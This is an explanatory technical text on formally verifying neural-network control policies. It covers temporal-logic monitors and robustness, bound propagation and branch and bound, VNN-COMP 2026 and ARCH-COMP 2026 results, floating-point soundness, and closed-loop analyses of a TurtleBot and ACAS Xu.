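The counter is a simple finite-state monitor. Such a monitor has a finite set of memory values, a starting value, and an update rule δ that computes the new memory value from the current value q and the next state s′. The combined system moves from (s, q) to (s′, δ(q, s′)). One memory value means "failed", and the property holds exactly when no run reaches that value.

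This works for any safety property with a finite-state monitor. By definition, every violation of a safety property becomes certain after finitely many steps, so the monitor can switch to "failed" at that point. A response deadline needs only one counter, for the oldest unanswered warning, even when warnings overlap, because braking answers all of them. Some safety properties need unlimited memory, such as "the robot never hands out more parcels than it has received". The number of parcels to track can grow without limit, so a finite monitor can check this property only up to a chosen maximum.

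The lamp counter multiplies the states of a finite model by at most five, but it can make a tool that computes reachable sets track several sets at once. If the possible speeds at some step run from 1.9 to 2.2 m/s, the counter may either reset or increase, so the tool has to follow both cases. It can merge sets with the same count, which leaves at most five at each step, but the merged sets are usually looser approximations.

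The counter takes only a few lines of code in a simulator. A user who can add code to the simulator could therefore check a timed rule even with a tester that handles only invariants, such as the one by Eniser and colleagues.

A policy network without memory that receives only the lamp and the speed must choose the same action at steps 7 and 8, even if the checker has the counter. If the right action depends on how long the lamp has been on, the designer must also make the count an input to the policy.

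### Endless loops and a navigating robot

This construction does not work for liveness properties, because no finite run can prove a violation. A user can instead add a counter and check "the robot reaches its target within 1,000 steps" in place of "the robot eventually reaches its target". Proving the deadline also proves the liveness property, but a robot that arrives at step 1,001 misses the deadline and still meets the original requirement.

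A finite run can reveal one kind of liveness failure. If the policy and environment are both deterministic and the loop returns to exactly the same state, everything since the previous visit to that state will repeat forever. In a finite model, a monitor can save a copy of one state and report a failure if that state recurs with no visit to the target in between. Saving the copy can roughly square the number of states. When states are continuous, a run may never reach the target and never repeat a state exactly, and this check will miss that failure.

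Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, looked for loops of this kind in policies for a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map. The robot's network receives seven lidar distances, taken 30° apart, and the direction and distance of the target. The network has two hidden layers of 16 neurons and chooses whether to move forward, turn left or turn right. The researchers trained 780 policies, 260 with each of three reinforcement-learning algorithms (DDQN, Reinforce and PPO), and kept only those that succeeded in at least 96% of training runs.

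They checked six properties of each policy with Marabou, a neural-network verifier. Three of these properties each concerned a single call to the policy and covered collisions with an obstacle ahead, slightly to the left or slightly to the right. For each one, Marabou searched for sensor readings where the obstacle was close enough to hit and the other directions were clear, but the policy's output was still to move forward. Requiring the other directions to be clear meant the robot could have turned, which excluded collisions that no policy could avoid.

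The other three properties concerned endless turning on the spot. Alternating between left and right turns takes two calls to the network per loop. A full circle to the left or right takes 12, since each turn is 30°. The turning angle matches the spacing between the lidar beams, so each turn shifts the readings by one place and adds only one new value. This let the researchers link successive calls without a map. If the robot turned a full circle and the readings repeated, a deterministic policy would keep turning forever.

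| | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies that broke at least one collision property, of 260 | 260 | 256 | 236 |
| Policies with an alternating loop, of 260 | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Full-circle queries with a definite answer, of 520 | 250 | 407 | 452 |
| Full-circle loops found | 112 | 125 | 56 |

Of the policies tested, 752 broke at least one collision property and 778 broke at least one of the six properties. Only two, both trained with PPO, satisfied all six. This is consistent with the 96% success rate in training, because a single bad input is enough to break a property, and training may rarely or never produce that input. The researchers confirmed on a physical robot that policies they had flagged behaved badly.

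Longer runs made the queries much harder. Collision queries usually took seconds, alternating loops took minutes, and full circles took hours. With a limit of 12 hours per query, 9.6% of the 4,680 queries timed out, all of them full-circle queries. Amir and colleagues report full-circle loop rates of 44.8% for DDQN, 30.7% for Reinforce and 12.4% for PPO, but these count only queries with a definite answer. For DDQN, this excludes more than half of the full-circle queries, so its true rate could be well above or below 44.8%.

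The loop checks are weaker than the liveness property the researchers wanted. They cover only turning on the spot, so a policy that keeps driving around an obstacle would pass. They also depend on surroundings that don't change. In one simulated example, placing an obstacle 30° to the robot's left changed the network's input, and the robot escaped its loop and reached the target. Random sensor noise might have the same effect. If the environment is random, a repeated state no longer proves that the robot is stuck.

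### Scoring a run against a timed rule

Counters become awkward to write by hand when a requirement combines several conditions and deadlines. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a language for such requirements. Its basic conditions are inequalities on measured values, such as d ≥ 10 for a distance d in metres. A user can join them with "and", "or" and "not", and add three operators with time windows:

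- G[a,b] φ: φ holds at every step from a to b steps ahead.
- F[a,b] φ: φ holds at some step in that window.
- φ U[a,b] ψ: ψ holds at some step in the window, and φ holds until then.

STL also gives each run a robustness value, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it fails. The distance from zero measures how far the run is from switching between the two. For d ≥ 10, the value at each step is d − 10. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. G takes the smallest value in its window and F takes the largest. For φ U ψ, each possible moment for ψ gets the smaller of ψ's value then and φ's lowest value before it, and the result is the largest of these.

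Here is a run of five steps:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d (m) | 14 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 16 |
| d − 10 | 4 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 6 |

The requirement "the distance is always at least 10 m", written G[0,4](d ≥ 10), has a robustness of −1 because the distance at the worst step is 1 m below the limit. The requirement "the distance reaches 15 m at some point", written F[0,4](d ≥ 15), has a robustness of 1 because the largest distance is 16 m, which is 1 m above the threshold.

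A more forgiving rule might allow short dips, as long as the distance is 10 m or more at some point within two steps of any moment. For the first three steps, this is G[0,2] F[0,2](d ≥ 10). The largest margin above 10 m within two steps is 4 m from step 0, 2 m from step 1 and 6 m from step 2. The run meets the rule by the smallest of these, 2 m.

Because all the time windows are bounded, a long enough finite run is always sufficient to determine whether the run satisfies the formula. In discrete time, a finite-state monitor can also check any such formula, although long or nested windows can make the monitor very large. Showing that an "eventually" without a deadline has failed still requires an infinite run.

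Different runs can have the same robustness. A run that dips to 9 m once and a run that stays at 9 m for ten steps both score −1 against "always at least 10 m". To distinguish them, the user has to write another formula that allows a short dip but not a long one.

### Requirements that conflict

A robot that never moves forward passes every collision check that Amir and colleagues used. They therefore also measured how cautious each policy was, by finding the shortest distance to an obstacle straight ahead at which the policy would still move forward. A binary search between 0.18 and 1 m found this distance to within 1 cm. Of the two policies that had passed all six checks, one had a minimum distance twice as long as the other's. A collision check alone cannot distinguish these two policies, though the more cautious one may take longer routes or fail to reach a target near an obstacle.

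The requirement also affects which training algorithm looks best. PPO's policies broke the fewest collision properties, but more of them had alternating loops than Reinforce's did. If the only failure condition is breaking any of the six properties, nearly every policy fails and the difference between the algorithms disappears.

Longer training did not always help either. The researchers saved five versions of each policy during training and looked for full-circle properties that an earlier version satisfied and a later one violated. They found 21 such reversals with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and one with PPO, even though all the versions had high success rates.

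Sometimes no policy can meet every requirement. Suppose a car must stop before any obstacle and must never brake harder than 3 m/s². At 30 m/s, braking at that limit takes 150 m. If an obstacle appears 100 m ahead, the car must brake at 4.5 m/s² to stop in time, so every policy breaks one of the rules. A verifier that checks both together will report a counterexample, and retraining cannot remove it. The engineer has to limit the situations that the requirement covers or decide which rule takes priority, for example by allowing harder braking when the car could not otherwise stop.

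Combining the rules in STL doesn't solve this, because "and" keeps only the lower robustness value. If a run has 3 m to spare on distance and 0.5 m/s² to spare on braking, the combined value is 0.5, and increasing the distance would not change it. The comparison also depends on the units. Measuring braking in cm/s² would turn 0.5 into 50 and make distance the lower value.

Sakano and colleagues warn that robustness values are not comparable across formulas, so their ROVER tool scores each requirement separately before weighting the scores by importance. A weighted sum can still let a large margin on one rule offset a failure on another. A rule that the policy must never break, such as avoiding collisions, therefore needs its own pass-or-fail result.

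## Access to the network: weights, supported layers, size and arithmetic

Once an engineer has written a requirement, a verifier needs the network to check it against. A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show what the verifier does with the weights:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),  with x between −1 and 1

Suppose y must never exceed 1.5. This network computes the absolute value of x, so the true maximum is 1, but a trained network doesn't come with such a simple formula.

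### Bounding the output

Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, passes a range through each operation in turn. Each ReLU here gives a value between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their sum between 0 and 2, and this bound doesn't prove the requirement. The method doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same x, which prevents them from reaching 1 together.

Linear relaxation keeps track of that dependence. If the input z of a ReLU ranges from l to u, with zero in between, the output never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

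ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the example, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1. This bound is exact, and it proves the requirement. Verifiers repeat the calculation through all the layers of a network, a method called bound propagation.

Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays at or below ReLU(z), so the tool has to choose a slope for the lower bound. Slope 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second gives y ≥ x, which allows values down to −1. Equal slopes give y ≥ 0, which is exact. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent.

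Sampling also finds the maximum of 1, at x = 1 and x = −1, but it proves nothing. Three more neurons can add a narrow spike to the same network:

2000 · [ReLU(x − 0.7) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.7005) + ReLU(x − 0.701)]

This term is zero except between 0.7 and 0.701, and at x = 0.7005 it raises y to about 1.7. Only about one random input in 10,000 gives an output above 1.5, so a test with 1,000 random inputs would miss the violation about nine times in ten. Queries alone can't rule out such a spike, but a tool that has the weights includes the three extra neurons when it computes its bounds.

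### Branch and bound

Linear relaxation is often too loose to settle a requirement at the first attempt. For example, the network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 and levels off at 0.5, like a capped acceleration command. For x between −1 and 1, the best bound from linear relaxation is y ≤ 0.75, so it can't prove that y stays below 0.6.

The tool can split the range at x = 0 and bound each half separately. When x is negative, both neurons output zero, so y = 0. When x is positive, the first neuron outputs x, and using a slope of 1 for the second neuron's lower bound gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Both halves meet the requirement, so it holds over the whole range.

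In this method, called branch and bound, the tool keeps splitting the pieces it can't settle, and it usually searches for counterexamples as well. If the requirement had been y ≤ 0.4, trying x = 1 would have shown a violation immediately.

Splitting the input range works best with few inputs. Halving each of the cruise controller's five inputs gives 32 pieces, but doing the same to the 3,072 values in a small colour image would give 2³⁰⁷². For large inputs, tools usually split on neurons instead, treating a neuron's on and off states as separate cases. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and the tool can compute exact bounds, so the search always finishes given enough time. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ones. CORA splits both at once.

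### Measuring how much of a region fails

ProVe calculates its violation rate by splitting the input region. It handles policies that score each action and select the highest-scoring one. Mazouni and colleagues explain that the user must first restate the requirement in terms of these scores, such as "braking scores higher than accelerating".

Suppose braking always scores 0.7 and accelerating scores ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. The policy accelerates when x is above 0.7 or below −0.7, so the true violation rate is 30%. ProVe bounds both scores in each piece of the input range. The piece is settled if the two ranges don't overlap, and otherwise ProVe splits it again.

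| Width of each piece | Safe | Violating | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.125 | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.0625 | 68.75% | 25% | 6.25% |

After the last row, the violation rate must lie between 25% and 31.25%. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later paper by ProVe's developers, describes the tool as sound and ε-complete, where ε is the precision at which it stops splitting. ProVe can also use another verifier, such as Neurify, to calculate the bounds for each piece.

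The pieces don't depend on each other, so ProVe can process many in parallel. But their number can grow quickly with the number of inputs. The TurtleBot policies that Amir and colleagues checked have nine inputs, and halving each input's range four times would give 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, pieces. ProVe avoids much of this work when it can settle large pieces early.

### Results from VNN-COMP 2026

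Eleven teams entered 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026, because Vanderbilt and Stony Brook universities each entered two. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list only seven tools for the previous year. The 2026 regular track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a requirement and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues report these totals for the four leading tools and for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier:

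| Tool | Proved | Violated | Share of instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46% |

These totals depend heavily on one benchmark of small sentence classifiers, which supplied almost a third of the instances. SuperSimple searches for a counterexample and then runs bound propagation without splitting. Its 46% gives a rough idea of what an owner could achieve without specialist knowledge. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it came second with no penalised answers.

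The next table shows the benchmarks most closely related to control, along with VGG16, the largest network in the competition.

| Benchmark | Network | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Tools that solved all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Drone controller, checked for stability | 275 | 6 | 80 | 2 |
| cersyve | Controllers with safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 3 |
| ACAS Xu | Turn advisories for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 3 |
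| LinearizeNN | Steering for a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 9 |
| VGG16 | Image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 1 |

The smallest network, the LSNC-ReLU drone controller, was among the hardest to verify. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 68 of its requirements and found counterexamples to the other 12. No other tool proved any of the requirements, although PyRAT had solved every instance of ACAS Xu and LinearizeNN. VGG16 has 500,000 times as many parameters as the drone controller, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG16 requirements. Those requirements concern small changes to the pixels of particular images, so the result doesn't mean that verifiers can handle a control policy of that size.

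### Why parameter count misleads

The number of unstable neurons often matters more than the number of parameters. A ReLU neuron is stable if its input stays positive, or stays negative, throughout the region the tool is checking. It then behaves as a linear function and needs no splitting. A small region leaves most neurons stable, even in a large network. In the MetaRoom benchmark, for instance, networks with up to 7.4 million parameters classify indoor scenes while the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Three tools solved 99 of its 100 instances. However, these camera movements are much smaller than those of a robot's camera between frames.

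A tool can cover a wide region of inputs even in a large network if the network has few inputs. One family of synthetic networks has two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero. Four verifiers solved all 32 instances over the full permitted range of inputs.

Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. ReluSplitter, a program by Li and Nguyen, rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable while every output stays the same. On the benchmark built with it, PyRAT solved 94 of 120 instances and α,β-CROWN solved all 120.

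Training also has a large effect. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method that keeps the network's output bounds tight, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows four of the classifiers, all for CIFAR-10, a standard image set. The permitted change is how much each pixel may vary.

| Network | Permitted change | Accuracy | Timeouts |
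|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 1.3% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 1.3% |

The larger permitted change led to fewer timeouts because Kaulen had trained the networks tested with it to withstand changes of that size. Those networks were also much less accurate. An owner who retrains a policy to make it easier to verify may also make it worse at its task, so they should check its performance after retraining.

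### When the exported file is not the whole policy

Even with the weights, an owner may not be able to give the verifier the policy that will run, because a verifier needs a method for bounding each type of layer in the network. Bright, for example, supports only fully connected and convolutional layers. Agate, a new tool in 2026, couldn't handle operations whose output size depends on the input.

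Benchmark designers often simplify networks to avoid such problems. For the competition's vision transformers (networks that process an image as a series of patches), they replaced one type of normalisation layer with another and cut the number of layers to two or three. These networks have an accuracy of about 60% and at most 76,000 parameters, while some robot policies have billions. The competition's object detector also has a much smaller core than the original design. An owner who reads that a tool supports transformers should therefore check which layers and sizes the tests covered.

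Policies that switch between networks cause another difficulty. In one database application, a first network chooses which of several others will process a query. Tools don't support this switch well, so the benchmark's designers trained a single larger network to replace them all, and any proof applies to that replacement rather than to the original networks. A driving policy with separate networks for towns and motorways would raise the same problem, unless a simple condition on the inputs, such as a speed limit, determined which one to use.

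Code outside the network file can change the meaning of a requirement. Suppose the cruise controller's software subtracts 60 from the gap in metres and divides by 20 before passing it to the network. The query "input below 40" would then cover gaps of up to 860 m, not 40 m. The software might also limit the network's command to 2 m/s² afterwards. Both steps are easy to add to the network as layers, since scaling is linear and the limit is 2 − ReLU(2 − y), where y is the command. The rule for choosing an action also matters. ACAS Xu gives the advisory with the lowest of its five outputs, so a user who assumed that the highest wins would check the wrong requirement.

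### Policies with memory

A single call doesn't determine what a recurrent policy will do. A one-neuron memory shows the problem. It starts at z₀ = 0 and receives an observation xₜ between −1 and 1 at each step:

zₜ = ReLU(xₜ + zₜ₋₁)

To prove that z₃ is at most 3, a tool can unroll the network into three copies and calculate bounds of 1, 2 and 3 in turn. RNSVerify passes its unrolled networks to a mixed-integer solver, which searches over ordinary variables and the neurons' on-or-off modes, so every extra step adds more modes to search.

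*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) reduces this work by calculating bounds before calling the solver. If every observation in the example were between 0.2 and 1, the neuron's input would always be positive. The tool could then replace the ReLU with a plain sum, leaving no modes to search. This helps only with neurons that the bounds show to be stable.

Another approach, from *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020), avoids unrolling the whole network by looking for a bound that grows steadily with time, such as zₜ ≤ t. If the bound holds at step t, the next value is at most t + 1, so the bound holds at the next step too. The solver has to find a suitable rate of growth, but each problem it solves covers only one layer, and this solving step was never the bottleneck in the experiments. If the bound is too loose to prove the requirement, the tool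 has to look for a tighter one.

A user could also treat the memory as an extra input and check a single call for every value it might hold. This check could report violations for memory values that no sequence of observations produces. RNN-ProVe, the sampling tool for policies with memory, uses a trained classifier of histories, so its error comes from both the classifier's mistakes and chance in the sampling. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with a total error of 5% and a confidence of 99.9%. The classifier is wrong on 1% of its validation set, and the remaining 4% is split equally between the uncertainty in that figure and the sampling error. Each of the two estimates requires about 10,000 histories.

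### Policies available only as a service

A customer who can only query the policy online could ask the supplier to run a verifier, but would have to trust both the result and the claim that the service runs the verified network. The supplier might also update the policy, which would make earlier tests and proofs out of date.

SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, was the only black-box tool in VNN-COMP 2026. It queries the network with inputs spread evenly over the permitted region, picks those with the most extreme outputs, and uses optimisation to push the outputs further. If it finds a violation, it returns a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network.

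SobolBox can report a requirement as proved if the most extreme outputs it finds all meet the requirement. That answer is unsound because the range of outputs found by a search lies inside the true range, whereas a proof needs a range that contains the true one. On the spike network above, SobolBox could find outputs between 0 and 1 and report that y never exceeds 1.5. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

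Most of SobolBox's "proved" answers were right. The competition gave it credit for 204 of them and penalised only two of its answers overall. Both errors were on a benchmark of image generators, where SobolBox correctly answered all nine instances in which the network meets the requirement and ten of the twelve in which the network violates it. SobolBox was also one of nine tools that "solved" the LinearizeNN benchmark, where it matched the leading verifiers on all 60 instances without proving any of them.

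This record doesn't show how SobolBox would perform on networks with rare failures, because the tool wasn't entered in SoundnessBench, a benchmark whose designers hide counterexamples from standard search methods. The scoring also rewards guessing at a level of certainty that would be too low for a car's brakes. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing "proved" raises a tool's score on average whenever the guess has more than a 15 in 16 chance of being right.

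Bugs can make white-box tools give wrong proofs too, and the competition can detect this only if another tool finds a counterexample or the answer is known in advance. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 requirements, while the next best tool reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with counterexamples and warned that it might not expose unsound tools. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but its score is weak evidence of this, because a program that always answered "proved" would have received the same score.

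### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

A sound verifier can give a proof that doesn't apply to the running policy. Most proofs treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round each result to a limited number of digits, so the order of operations can change the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't store 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000. Subtracting first, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1, gives 1.

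In earlier years, VNN-COMP allowed a counterexample to break the requirement's conditions by a small tolerance. This slightly enlarged the permitted region, so one tool could correctly prove the original requirement while another received credit for a "violation" just outside the original region. Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. The input must satisfy its conditions exactly, and the organisers run it through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks. If the output also satisfies the conditions for a violation exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points but doesn't count against a proof.

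For example, on a 50-instance benchmark named after adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, and Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one instance must have earned points for both answers, and no tool was penalised. Under the 2026 rule, the output in such a case was within 0.0001 of a violation. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no fixed reference program can settle these cases for every computer.

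For an ordinary policy, an owner can allow for rounding by proving a stricter requirement. If the command must stay below 2 m/s², they could prove that it stays below 1.99 and check that outputs on the car's own computer differ from the reference by much less than 0.01. They should also verify the final version of the network, because changes such as storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory produce a different network.

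This margin may not protect against a network designed to deceive the verifier. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of floating-point operations and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. A sum like the one above could act as the detector, since it gives 0 on one system and 1 on another, and later layers can amplify the difference.

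Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which means bounding the network's exact output, from practical soundness, which means bounding the output that the deployed system actually computes. They argue that practical soundness takes significantly more computation. PyRAT's developers say the tool maintains floating-point soundness on ordinary processors, but a user would still need to know whether this covers the deployed system's hardware and order of operations.

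The attacks show that wrong proofs are possible, but not how often they occur with normally trained networks. The attacks matter most when the owner didn't train the network and has reason to distrust whoever did.

### Neuron coverage

Researchers have also used access to the network to guide testing. Programmers often measure what share of a program's code their tests run. In 2017, DeepXplore introduced a similar measure for neural networks called neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. DeepXplore looks for disagreements between networks and also adjusts its inputs to activate more neurons. In 2018, DeepTest applied the measure to driving networks. It added effects such as rain, fog and rotation to camera images, and favoured combinations that raised coverage.

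The spike network shows why high coverage can be misleading. The inputs 1 and −1 together activate all five of its neurons, so these two tests give 100% coverage. Both outputs are 1, and the tests miss the violation at 0.7005. The failure depends on a particular combination of neuron values, which coverage doesn't measure.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage improves testing. They took existing methods for generating misleading inputs and added a term that rewards coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and a bias towards certain predictions. A low score can still show that some neurons were never active, but these results give little reason to use coverage as a target.

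## Modelling the physical system and following it under the policy

A proof about single calls to a network doesn't cover how the physical system responds. It can show that a policy orders a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead, but not that the turn comes early enough or that the next advisory won't undo it. Showing that requires a model of the aircraft and a method for following it under the policy. Researchers have examined one set of networks, built for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, both with single-call proofs and with such a model, and the results were very different.

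### Single advisories and whole encounters

Once a second, ACAS Xu issues an unmanned aircraft one of five advisories on how to turn: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). Its developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that take up less than 3 MB in total. The system selects a network based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft loses vertical separation from the other aircraft (the intruder). Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and takes as input the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. It outputs a score for each advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

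Katz, Barrett and colleagues, in *Reluplex* (2017), checked ten single-call properties of these networks:

| Property | Checks | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: with a distant, much slower intruder, "clear of conflict" scores below a set threshold | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2: in similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 and 4: with an intruder straight ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 84 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
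| 5 to 10: the advice is consistent within a particular region | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The 35 violations of property 2 were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory. The researchers planned to remove the other violation, a real discrepancy with the lookup table, by retraining.

In 2017, the 41 proofs of property 1 took more than four and a half days of computing time. The three tools that solved the whole ACAS Xu benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 had a limit of 116 seconds for each check.

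None of the ten properties covers collisions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether the networks keep aircraft apart. They assumed perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which make the system's task easier. They counted an encounter as unsafe if the aircraft came within 500 ft of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

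Their method works backwards from the unsafe states:

1. Divide the unsafe states into 1,267,200 small sets, according to position, heading, both speeds, the previous advisory, and whether the aircraft are also closing vertically.
2. For each set, use the equations of motion to calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the networks on them, and discard any state where the networks would have given a different advisory.
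4. Repeat until no states remain, or until one lies more than 60,760 ft from the intruder, where the system isn't yet active.

If no states remain, no encounter can end in that unsafe set. If the search gets beyond 60,760 ft, it has found a complete encounter that ends in the set.

Because of the rounding, the method only has to run the networks on a finite list of inputs. These queries are enough for a proof because the network never receives an input between the points on the list. The method therefore needs no access to the weights and works with networks of any size and layer type. However, a proof covers only an aircraft that rounds its inputs before calling the network, and the list grows quickly with the number of state variables.

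The counterexamples don't have this limitation, because Bak and Tran replay each one on the original system without rounding. If the replay is safe, they make the grid finer and search again.

Over the full range of speeds, the search usually took less than a minute to find an encounter that was unsafe in the original system. In one case, the aircraft begins to turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but flies too slowly to get out of the way. A longer range might fix that. In another, more worrying case, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turn it back, causing a collision that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

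Bak and Tran then looked for conditions in which the system is safe. They proved the rounded system safe with the aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, and the proof took about 32 minutes. They found an unsafe encounter in the original system between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, at 964.1 ft/s.

Even the successful proof checks for collisions only once a second, so an encounter that is unsafe only between two checks could go undetected. For example, two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 ft/s each would cross the 1,000-ft-wide danger zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets would extend the analysis to continuous time.

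Random simulation found far fewer of these failures. In 150 million random encounters at equal altitude, about one in 88,000 was unsafe, and the aircraft flew no faster than 452 ft/s in any of those. The backward search found an unsafe case at 882 ft/s. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, simulation found about seven unsafe encounters in 150 million.

These results show that collisions can occur under ideal conditions even when 84 out of 84 proofs confirm that the networks never output "clear of conflict" for an intruder straight ahead. They concern an early prototype, so they don't establish that ACAS Xu itself is unsafe.

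### Following a set of states forwards

Bak and Tran could step backwards exactly because the aircraft's motion between advisories follows linear equations. Most closed-loop verifiers work forwards from the starting states and over-approximate whatever they can't calculate exactly. For the cruise-control car, such a tool repeats four steps 50 times:

1. Work out which inputs the network could receive from the current set of states.
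2. Bound the commands it could give for those inputs, for example by bound propagation.
3. Follow the car's equations for 0.1 s under those commands, covering every moment in between.
4. Check whether the resulting set overlaps the forbidden gaps.

Steps 2 and 3 both add some error, and how a tool joins them matters more than the size of either error. Suppose a state x starts between −1 and 1, the policy's action is u = −0.5x, and the next state is x + u, so each step halves x. A tool that keeps only the ranges of x and u (−0.5 to 0.5 for u) has to allow for x = 1 together with u = 0.5, a pair the policy never produces. It therefore computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state.

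| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True limit on the size of x | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| Limit with x and u treated as independent | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.38 | 5.06 | 7.59 |

After five steps the computed set is 243 times too wide, even though the bound on the action is exact at each step. Everett describes two published methods that make the same assumption, that the controller can output its extreme values at every state.

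Splitting the starting set helps because a narrower range of x allows fewer impossible pairs. With ten equal pieces, the limit after five steps falls from 7.59 to 0.79, and with 100 pieces it falls to 0.11. This is practical for one variable, but splitting each of the car's six state variables into ten would produce a million pieces.

### Keeping the link between state and action

A better remedy is to track how the state and action depend on the unknown starting value, s. The tool stores the state as the formula s instead of the range from −1 to 1, and the action as −0.5s. Their sum is 0.5s, and after five steps the formula is s/32, which gives the true limit of 0.031.

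Real networks aren't linear, so the formula needs an error term. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting values plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. Sasaki and colleagues describe two tools that use Taylor models, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach. CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models for the plant with linear bounds for the network, so that the action remains a function of the state.

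The error term can cause the same problem as before. If the tool knows the action only to within 0.01, each step adds an error of up to 0.01 to the state. A tool that treats the accumulated error in x and its effect on u as independent gets a limit of 0.16 on x after five steps. If the tool gives each new error its own symbol, it can work out that later actions halve that error too, and the limit falls to 0.05.

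Zonotopes are sets built from shared symbols in this way. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow powers and products of the symbols, so they can represent the curved sets that nonlinear equations produce. For example, if one variable is s and another is s², the possible pairs form a curve. A polynomial zonotope can describe that curve exactly, while a box around it would include the pair (0, 1), which can't occur. But the number of symbols grows with every step, so a tool eventually has to merge some of them and lose some of the information about how the variables are related.

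### What the tools managed in 2026

The four tools that took part in ARCH-COMP 2026 were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The organisers supplied equations for all 12 benchmarks. The networks have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, and are much smaller than some that VNN-COMP tools can analyse in isolation.

The table gives the time each tool took to prove some of the requirements. A dash means that the tool's developers reported no result.

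| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 412 s | 135 s | – | no proof |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | 67 s | – | 825 s |
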